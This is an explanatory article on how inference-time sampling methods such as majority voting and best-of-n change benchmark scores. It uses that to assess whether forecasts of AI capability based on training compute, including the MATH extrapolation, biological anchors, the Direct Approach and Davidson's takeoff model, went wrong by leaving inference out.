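# Inference-time sampling and forecasts of AI capability based on training compute

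## Training compute, inference compute and what a benchmark score measures

Inference-time sampling means running a trained language model several times on one question, or letting it write at greater length, and using the extra output to reach a better answer. The extra output requires more computation when the model is used (inference compute), in addition to the computation used to build it (training compute). Many forecasters of AI capability plot scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) against only training compute or model size, then extend the line. Because scores also depend on inference compute, these forecasts can be wrong when inference compute changes.

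### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In between sit the model's parameters, or weights: billions of numbers that the developer sets by training, which means feeding the model text and nudging each weight so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training run. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Two approximations turn these counts into costs:

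training compute ≈ 6ND

inference compute ≈ 2N per token

Nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication, in which each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model takes 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if each weight changed. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weights coding model, explains, it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. The total is therefore 6N per training token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this accounting to study how prediction error falls as models, datasets and compute grow. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calls it the standard approximation and counts 2N for each token in the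 question as well as in the answer.

A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, the figure Sardana and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3 family. Training it takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Answering one question, with 500 tokens of question and 500 of answer, takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run uses as much compute as 45 billion such answers.

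Drawing 100 answers to each question on a 500-question benchmark takes 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used in the training run. An evaluator can therefore raise inference compute by two orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) while adding almost nothing to the total, whereas raising training compute by two OOM requires a new run that uses a hundred times as much compute as the old one. Over a popular model's lifetime, generating all its answers often takes more compute than training it did, as Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) point out in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report from the research group Epoch AI. A benchmark score, however, depends on the inference compute used per question, not on the lifetime total.

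Both formulas have limits. The 2N figure leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. In the fuller formula from Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction of 2N equal to the text's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values the model carries per token). At a width of 8,192, attention adds about 1% for a 1,000-token text but doubles the compute per token for a 98,000-token text, so 2N understates the compute for very long answers. Some models also use only part of their weights on each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such a "mixture of experts", in which a routing rule sends each token to only some blocks of weights. For these models, N should be the number of parameters active per token, because the total parameter count would overstate both training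 and inference compute.

### How a model produces a sample

At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample.

Temperature controls how often a model samples less likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives a token with logit u a probability proportional to exp(u/t), where t is the temperature. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at t = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At t = 0.5, the most likely token rises to 87% and the least likely drops below 2%. At t = 2, they are 51% and 19%. A low temperature tends to make individual answers better but less varied.

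Two samples can differ because a single unlikely draw changes the text on which every later probability depends. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on testing code-writing models, describes differences ranging from a renamed variable to an entirely different algorithm. Commercial services still return varying answers at temperature 0, even though the software should then always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to servers that process several users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a rounding difference can presumably decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

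### Ways of turning samples into a score

Greedy decoding selects the most probable token at every step and produces one answer per question. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Generating each token of the trace takes 2N FLOPs, the same as any other token.

Majority voting draws k samples and returns the most common final answer. Its accuracy is written as maj@k. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed this method as a replacement for greedy decoding.

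Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one a scoring rule ranks highest. The rule may be a verifier (a program or trained model that judges whether a sample is correct) or something cruder.

Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. It measures what the model can produce, and a user benefits from the extra samples only if they can tell which ones are correct.

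If a single sample solves a problem with probability p, then at least one of k independent samples solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the programming model Codex, shows three example problems that one sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, the first two are almost certain to be solved, and the third has a 39% chance. Coverage, the average probability that at least one sample is correct, rises from 36% to about 80% across the three problems. The gain comes from problems the model rarely solves, so sampling raises the score a lot on a benchmark with many of those, and not at all on one made up of problems the model always or never solves.

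The same paper shows how much the measures can differ for one model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic tests, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex solved 37.7% with a single sample. It solved 44.5% when Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples and kept the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model itself, a best-of-n rule that needs no tests. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 samples passed. Training compute was identical in all three cases, so a HumanEval score cannot be interpreted without knowing the sampling procedure. For comparison, a 40-fold increase in parameters, from 300 million to 12 billion, raised the single-sample score of an earlier stage of the same model family from 13.2% to 28.8%.

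### A score has at least two inputs

A benchmark score S can be written as

S = f(C, B, X)

where C is training compute, B is the inference budget (the limit on samples, tokens, time or money that the evaluation allows per question), and X is everything else: the training data, the algorithms, the prompts, the tools, the scoring rule. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes a model's error in deployment in much the same way, as a function of parameters, training tokens, the method of using the model and the two kinds of compute.

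To see what goes wrong when a forecaster leaves out B, suppose that the score rises by b points for each OOM of training compute and by g points for each OOM of inference budget:

S = a + b log₁₀ C + g log₁₀ B

A forecaster collects scores from evaluations that all used the same budget B₀ and plots them against C. The points fall exactly on a straight line with slope b. The budget doesn't appear as a separate term in the fit because g log₁₀ B₀ is constant and becomes part of the intercept, along with a. If evaluators later use a budget B₁ instead, scores will differ from the line by g log₁₀(B₁/B₀) points.

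Suppose b is 10 and g is 5, values that are invented but not absurd. Switching from one sample per question to 100 then raises scores by 10 points, as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. If the training compute of leading models grows tenfold every two years, the forecaster's predicted date for the score is two years too late, even though the training forecast is exactly right. The ratio b/g, here 2, is the number of OOM of inference compute needed to replace one OOM of training compute.

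The forecast can also be too high. If inference budgets were already growing alongside training compute during the period the data cover, the fitted slope includes gains that came from inference, and the forecast will overshoot once budgets stop growing. The constant also includes the effect of X, as it does that of B. Cleaner data or a better prompt will also push scores above the line, so a forecast that came out too low is not by itself evidence about sampling.

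It is still legitimate to fit benchmark scores to training compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training FLOP and finds it predictable, as the formula above implies when the evaluation procedure is fixed. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses separate laws for the effects of training compute and the number of samples, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises model size, training tokens and number of samples together. Forecasts become unreliable when the evaluation procedure changes and the forecaster's equation has no term for it.

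Evaluation procedures change over time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report that FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, began with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, and that evaluators now commonly allow a million. The researchers, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six leading models on five benchmarks well past the usual limits. The last column below is calculated from their averages and serves as g.

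| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
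| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The value of g varies by benchmark. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger produced no meaningful gain, so a forecaster could have ignored inference there without losing accuracy. TerminalBench scores look just as flat, but the limit there went up very little. The figures are rough because the FrontierMath row rests on 12 problems and the spread between models is about as large as the average gain. They are also generous, since McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was right, which brings the measure close to pass@k.

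The straight-line formula also understates the possible error in a forecast, because it assumes that a bigger budget improves all models equally. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on cybersecurity tasks, newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones. It estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate is roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. Across the past year's releases, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so if growth is exponential, each doubling of task length takes five-eighths as long. Because the slope depends on the budget even when every model gets the same one, a forecaster can misjudge the pace of progress even if evaluators never change their settings.

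### The claim about missed forecasts

All this makes it plausible, but does not show, that forecasts based on training compute or parameter count underestimated AI because the forecasters neglected inference-time sampling. Villalobos and Atkinson made part of this argument in 2023, when they observed that forecasters use the well-studied link between training compute and capability, while the effect of inference compute had received less attention. The claim raises two questions.

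One question is how large the omitted effect was, meaning how much smaller a particular forecast's error would have been if the forecaster had also known the inference budget in advance, with nothing else changed. Data, algorithms and prompts could also explain part of the error. The other question is which forecasters omitted the effect. A forecaster may have modelled inference explicitly, drawn a trend through scores that already included sampling, or asked people for their judgement without fitting any curve to compute. The criticism that forecasters neglected inference applies very differently to these cases.

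## How forecasts derived capability from training compute or model size

To forecast capability from training compute or model size, forecasters collect models of different sizes, fit a curve relating compute or parameter count to some measure of performance, and extend the curve to find the scale required for the performance in question. They then project how fast the largest training runs will grow to estimate the year that scale will be reached. Some forecasters skip this second projection and say only that the required scale is out of reach.

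### From prediction error to a date

The smoothest curves describe loss, a measure of prediction error. To compute it, an experimenter has the model read existing text, notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages −ln p. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that one formula fits the loss of models trained on images, video and mathematics problems:

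L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is parameter count or training compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and x₀ and α are fitted constants. For language, the fit comes from the GPT-3 paper, whose data show no floor yet: L = (C/(3.47 × 10⁸))^(−0.048), with C in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Raising C from 1,000 to 10,000 petaflop-days lowers the loss from 1.84 to 1.65, which raises the model's typical probability for the correct next token from 16% to 19%. The improvement is small, but each further tenfold increase in compute brings a similar one, and that regularity encouraged people to extrapolate.

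Kaplan and colleagues also studied how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They concluded that model size should grow as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times larger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, put the exponent near 0.5, which makes the model only 3.2 times larger and leaves more compute for data. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute. Forecasts based on parameter count alone were therefore already unreliable by 2022, for a reason unrelated to inference.

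A scaling law for loss does not include an inference budget. Loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, so there are no answers to sample, vote on or select. Sampling matters only when a forecaster converts loss, or training compute directly, into a score on questions the model has to answer.

The last step converts the compute requirement into a date. Suppose the target needs C* FLOP, today's largest run uses C₀, and the largest run grows by r orders of magnitude a year. The largest run will then reach C* after log₁₀(C*/C₀)/r years. An error of one order of magnitude in C*, whatever caused it, moves the date by 1/r years.

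### The 10³⁵-parameter extrapolation

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with 5,000 reserved for testing. A program marks an answer correct if it matches the reference answer or is an equivalent way of writing it. The paper tested models from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Assuming that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, it calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who doesn't much like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

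Their results are enough to reproduce the figure:

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS exercises, then MATH | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS exercises, then MATH | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS exercises, then MATH | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS exercises, then MATH | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | MATH only | 5.6% |
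| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

AMPS is a 23-gigabyte collection of mathematics exercises that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled to teach models the basics. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the smallest, and its accuracy is 1.5 points higher. Since 15 times is 1.18 orders of magnitude, accuracy rises by about 1.3 points per order of magnitude. At that rate, the 33.1-point gain from 6.9% to 40% would take another 26 orders of magnitude, or roughly 10³⁵ parameters in total.

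The extrapolation covers 26 OOM, about 22 times the 1.2 OOM spanned by the data, so small changes in the scores can shift the predicted model size by many OOM. A least-squares line through all four GPT-2 scores gives 10³⁶ parameters. If the largest GPT-2 had scored half a point higher, not much more than the sampling error on 5,000 questions (about 0.4 points), the endpoint calculation would give 10²⁸. The two GPT-3 scores obtained with examples in the prompt have a steeper slope, 1.9 points per OOM, and give 10²⁹. All of these models are far too large to build, so noise in the scores doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong. The error must have come from assuming that accuracy would keep following that line with everything else held constant.

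Training data was one of the things held constant, since every GPT-2 model on the trend line had trained on the same AMPS exercises. The line therefore could not show how much the exercises helped. The 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 5.4% with them, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 5.2% for a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without them, so the exercises helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters.

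The inference procedure was constant too. GPT-2 used beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial answers at each step and returns the most probable complete one. This takes roughly 20 times the compute of greedy decoding, but the extra compute is spent searching for the answer to which the model already assigns the highest probability. GPT-3 generated up to 20 tokens at temperature 0. Larger models use more inference compute per token, which a trend in parameters already includes, but the number of answers and their permitted length stayed the same.

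When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to write a full solution before its final answer, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They attributed the drop to wrong steps causing errors in later ones. When they gave the 0.7-billion-parameter model the reference solution up to the final answer, it still got only about 40% right, so a model of this size had trouble using even a correct solution. Training on solutions did help the 1.5-billion-parameter model a little when it answered directly, raising its accuracy from 6.3% to 6.9%.

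These results suggested at the time that longer answers did not improve accuracy and could lower it, but they came from a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3. The prompts for GPT-3 left out worked solutions to save space, and a 20-token limit left no room for one anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues thought writing out steps might raise accuracy once those steps no longer led models to wrong answers, but they had no data for including such a gain in the extrapolation.

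"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy on MATH if the scaling trend continued. It concluded that progress on MATH would need new algorithms, but gave no date. Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored about 50% in mid-2022.

Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, tested how accurately benchmark scores can be extrapolated from training compute. He predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones, using results from eleven model families that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. Extrapolating by one order of magnitude gave an average error of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. The average score is easier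 to predict because some tasks improve suddenly while others stall, and these deviations partly cancel.

Owen's fits do not include inference compute as a variable, so his test shows how well the method works when evaluators keep testing models in much the same way. Under that condition, it predicts a broad average fairly well and a single task poorly. His 6-point error is about what a tenfold increase in inference budget added on Humanity's Last Exam in tests by McFadyen and colleagues, so a budget change of that size could double the error of an otherwise typical forecast. MATH is a single benchmark, and the extrapolation to 40% on it was 26 times longer than those Owen found hard for single tasks.

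### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast that gives a date is Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), in the form of a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimates the required training compute in six ways, which she calls anchors, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She does not use benchmarks.

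Three of the anchors, which together get 65% of the weight, suppose that the model is a neural network about as computationally powerful as the brain. The training requirement is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Training requires K × P^α effective horizons, where P is the parameter count and K and α are estimated from existing scaling results.

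Cotra estimates run-time compute, F, at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She derives the parameter count, P, from F and two other estimates. Synapse firing rates, the speed of speech and reading, and human reaction times all suggest between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second, and typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass. The resulting distribution for P centres on 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

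The forecast therefore already includes inference compute, but as a factor that raises the training requirement. A larger F means a larger model, which needs more training data, so raising F by one OOM raises the training requirement by more than one OOM. With repeated sampling, by contrast, extra inference compute makes up for less training. F measures the model's size, and Cotra's formula has no term for how many times the model is run, which is what repeated sampling increases. In a companion report on the brain's computing power, Open Philanthropy calls the relationship between the hardware for training a system and the hardware for running it central to its interest in the topic.

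Cotra notes in a footnote that researchers can often choose how many forward passes a model runs per second, and says she is assuming human speed. Her example of when they might choose a faster rate is a training run that would otherwise take too long. She treats extra passes as a way to save time and does not consider using them to improve answers.

Cotra's report converts the training requirement to a date using three trends, which Epoch AI lists in a summary of the report. The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If the halving time for algorithms is 2.5 years, the three trends together increase the effective compute of the largest run by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year before any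 limits apply. At that rate, raising the training requirement by one order of magnitude delays the date by about 2.6 years. The median date is 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050.

At that rate, accounting correctly for sampling would have adjusted a very uncertain forecast only modestly. If two OOM of inference compute replace one OOM of training compute, as in the invented example earlier, running the model a hundred times on each task would bring the date forward by 2.6 years. The effective horizon matters much more. Cotra considers horizons from one to 10⁹ subjective seconds, and her central training requirement runs from 10³² FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁷ for long ones, a difference of five OOM, or about 13 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, similarly contrasts the growth of compute, which looked steady, with the amount required, for which there were only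 intuitively appealing guesses.

### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach* (Epoch AI, 2023), Barnett and Besiroglu tried to forecast capability without using the brain as a reference point. They used the scaling law for loss to estimate how much training would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a human expert's over a whole piece of work, such as a scientific paper. Such a model could write the papers itself, so the compute needed to train it is an upper bound on the training compute needed to automate the work.

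Loss has a direct connection to telling texts apart. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the floor is the evidence per token, on average, that an ideal judge reading human text gets against the hypothesis that the model wrote it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens the last two terms add up to 0.25. Odds of ten to one require ln 10, or 2.3, units of evidence. An ideal judge would therefore need only about nine tokens. To last through a 5,000-token paper, the excess loss would have to fall to 0.0005.

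If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss in this formula shrinks as C^(−0.15). Making the required text ten times longer therefore multiplies the training requirement by about 10^6.5. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge would, so Barnett and Besiroglu apply a correction for the difference. A tenfold change in this correction also changes the training requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. They then use projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to convert the requirement into a date, much as Cotra's report does.

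Barnett and Besiroglu's method does not account for inference compute. It describes text sampled directly from the model, one token at a time. If a developer generates a hundred papers and publishes the best one, the published papers follow a different distribution, which the loss does not describe. This omission matters less than it would in a best guess, because the method gives an upper bound on the training compute needed. If selection achieves the same quality with less training, the bound still holds but is looser. But the resulting date will be too late for this reason alone if it is read as a central estimate.

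### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's work and gave inference compute two separate roles. His subject is takeoff, the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He measures progress in effective compute:

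effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software here means the quality of the training algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half the compute for the same result counts as a doubling of software. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10⁴ times the effective compute of 20% automation, though anything from 10 to 10⁸ times is plausible. Davidson then simulates how quickly effective compute grows by that factor as investment rises and AI takes over part of the research. The median takeoff, from 20% to full automation, is about three years.

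The full *Takeoff speeds report* separates tasks that AI can perform from tasks it could automate, because inference compute limits how many copies of an AI can run. An AI may be able to do half of all cognitive tasks, but it can't replace the people who do them if there are only enough chips to run one copy. The simulation therefore tracks the compute available for running models as well as for training them.

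Davidson says that his model allows for using enormous amounts of run-time compute to reach full automation sooner. Unlike Cotra's model, his simulation lets run-time compute substitute for training compute, so an AI whose training falls short of a task can still do it by using more compute on the task.

The amounts could be enormous, judging by Cotra's figures. A model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second uses 7 × 10²² FLOP in a working year of 250 eight-hour days. Her central estimate of training compute for a medium horizon is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which would be enough to run the trained model for about 400 billion working years. A developer with the hardware for such a training run could use a thousand times the usual compute on each task and still have a very large workforce.

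Davidson's median year for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's framework with the same distribution of training requirements. The comparison combines the effects of inference, higher maximum spending on the largest training run, and faster research as AI automates parts of it, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from inference.

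Davidson expects AI to be cheaper than people as soon as it can do a task, because renting enough hardware to match a common estimate of the brain's computing speed cost about $10 an hour. But in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he allows that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run, with the price falling later. In that case, he writes, it is more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable than when AI can first do the task. A system that reaches a high score through heavy sampling is an example.

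### Does the charge of neglect hold?

The works differ in what they did about inference, and the criticism has to differ with them.

| Work | What it extrapolates from | What it predicts | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues; Hoffmann and colleagues | Parameters, tokens, training FLOP | Loss | Does not arise |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Parameters | Accuracy on MATH | Fixed procedure; written steps tested once |
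| Cotra | Training FLOP | Date of transformative AI | Fixed by comparison with the brain |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Training FLOP, through loss | Upper bound on requirements, and a date | Omitted |
| Davidson | Effective training compute | Speed and date of automation | Modelled, as a substitute and as a limit on copies |
| Owen | Training FLOP | Benchmark scores | Omitted |

Leaving inference-time compute out of these forecasts counts as neglect only if evidence of its effect was available. For games, such evidence existed well before any of the forecasts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured the strength of AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of the chess and Go program AlphaZero, with and without search. The network playing its first choice of move had an Elo rating of 3,055. When the program also used the network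 to explore possible continuations before each move, its rating was 5,185. With a gap of 2,130 Elo points, the weaker player almost never wins. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists this kind of search, along with repeated sampling and chain-of-thought prompting, as a way of using more compute at run time to improve performance.

Go, however, has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can explore a continuation and train on the result. In July 2020, the date of Cotra's draft, it was not obvious that anything similar would work for a language model, and none of the main results on sampling from language models had appeared. Cotra knew that run-time compute was adjustable and openly simplified by holding it at human speed, so it would be harsh to say she neglected it.

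The case against the MATH extrapolation is stronger, because several results on inference-time compute were published during 2021. In April, Jones measured the trade-off between training and search on a board game. In July, the Codex paper reported results on repeated sampling. In October, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues reported large gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from a trained verifier that chose among samples. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Codex paper for the prospect that a few more orders of magnitude of scale would solve its programming problems, but they do not mention its sampling results.

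Still, coverage was no use on MATH without a way to pick out the correct answer. Programming problems come with tests, and the GSM8K result needed a verifier trained for the purpose, but nothing in a competition answer such as 2/3 shows whether it is right. Hendrycks and colleagues had looked for a sign of correctness in the model's confidence. When they compared correct answers with incorrect ones, the correct answer had the higher confidence 68.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is a weak basis for selection, and the comparison was between answers to different problems, which is easier than choosing among answers to the same one. This result and the failure of written steps gave them little reason in 2021 to expect much from inference. Given the Codex results, however, they could have stated that the 10³⁵ figure applied to one answer per problem under one decoding procedure.

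By 2023 that excuse no longer applied. Davidson had already included a version of the trade-off between training and inference compute in his simulation, and Villalobos and Atkinson published their survey of it at Epoch AI only months after *The Direct Approach* appeared there. Barnett and Besiroglu, and later Owen, left inference out even though the relevant results were well known in their field. Their narrower claims still hold, because Barnett and Besiroglu give an upper bound and Owen measures how well compute predicts scores under the usual testing conditions. Leaving inference out becomes a mistake when someone uses either claim to predict the best score a lab will report with whatever inference budget it chooses.

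## Majority voting over sampled answers

Majority voting needs no tests or trained verifier, so it can be used on competition problems, where Hendrycks and colleagues found no reliable sign that an answer is right. Minerva used this method to score 50% on MATH.

### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google, who wrote *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied it as follows:

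1. Prompt the model to write a reasoning trace before its answer. Wang and colleagues did this for arithmetic by putting eight worked examples before each question.
2. Draw k samples at a temperature above zero, so that the traces differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning. For arithmetic, their program took the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

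The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why counting answers can help. Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled trace subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave 25. The researchers supposed that correct traces tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty traces tend to make different mistakes and reach different answers. Voting fails when many traces make the same mistake.

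### When the vote finds the right answer

Take a question with two possible answers, where each sample is correct with probability p = 0.6. Three votes return the correct answer if at least two samples are correct:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If each vote is independently correct with probability p = 0.6, the majority is correct with probability 0.683 for five votes and about 0.98 for 101. At p = 0.4 the same formula gives 0.352 for three votes, so voting lowers the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument about juries in 1785.

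With many possible answers, the correct one doesn't need more than half the votes. It only has to be more likely than each wrong answer taken separately. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, work out how quickly the vote settles. If there are m possible answers and the most likely one leads the runner-up by a probability gap δ, then

P(k votes miss the most likely answer) ≤ (m − 1) e^(−kδ²/2)

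The probability that a majority vote misses the model's most likely answer falls exponentially with the number of samples. For a given error rate, the number of samples needed grows as 1/δ², where δ is the gap in probability between the two most likely answers, so halving the gap quadruples the samples needed. The bound assumes independent samples and a single most likely answer, and it doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct.

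Two invented problems show both outcomes. On the first, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. On the second, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.35, and its other answers rarely repeat. The table shows how often the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

| Votes | Correct 0.4, six wrong answers at 0.1 | Correct 0.3, one wrong answer at 0.35 |
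|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 76% | 42% |
| 40 | 99% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 2% |

Majority voting gets the first problem right, even though most individual samples get it wrong. On the second problem, voting improves accuracy at first but eventually lowers it. The first few votes eliminate answers that don't repeat, which leaves a nearly even contest between the two leading answers. The wrong one is slightly more common, but it takes hundreds of votes before it wins almost every time.

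As the number of votes grows, accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is correct. More sampling from the same model can't raise this limit. Accuracy doesn't always rise steadily towards it. On a benchmark split evenly between the two invented problems, accuracy would rise from 35% with one vote to 67% with 40, then fall towards 50%.

### What voting added in 2022

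Wang and colleagues tested four language models of the time, using two versions of GPT-3. They drew 40 samples per question, repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. The comparison was with a single greedy answer that also included a reasoning trace. These were the scores on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems:

| Model | Parameters | One greedy answer | 40 votes | Gain (points) |
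|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 175 billion | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |

These figures are old, and GSM8K no longer distinguishes good models from mediocre ones. On other tests, majority voting raised PaLM's score by 12.5 points on AQuA (algebra questions), 7.6 on SVAMP (short arithmetic problems), 6.3 on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA.

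Larger models generally gained more on GSM8K, and Wang and colleagues saw the same trend within the LaMDA family. Size doesn't explain all of the variation, since the two versions of GPT-3 had the same number of parameters and one gained twice as much as the other. The trend also stopped once a model was already good at a task. On MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, voting raised LaMDA's accuracy from 51.8% to 75.7% but PaLM's only from 94.7% to 99.3%. Voting should help most at intermediate accuracy, because a weak model's most common answer is usually wrong and a strong model's single answers leave little to correct.

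Voting, like the larger budgets in AISI's cybersecurity tests, can therefore change the slope of a trend as well as its height. From UL2 to PaLM, the GSM8K score rises 52 points with greedy answers and 67 points with voting. (The models differ in more than size, so neither figure measures the effect of parameters alone.)

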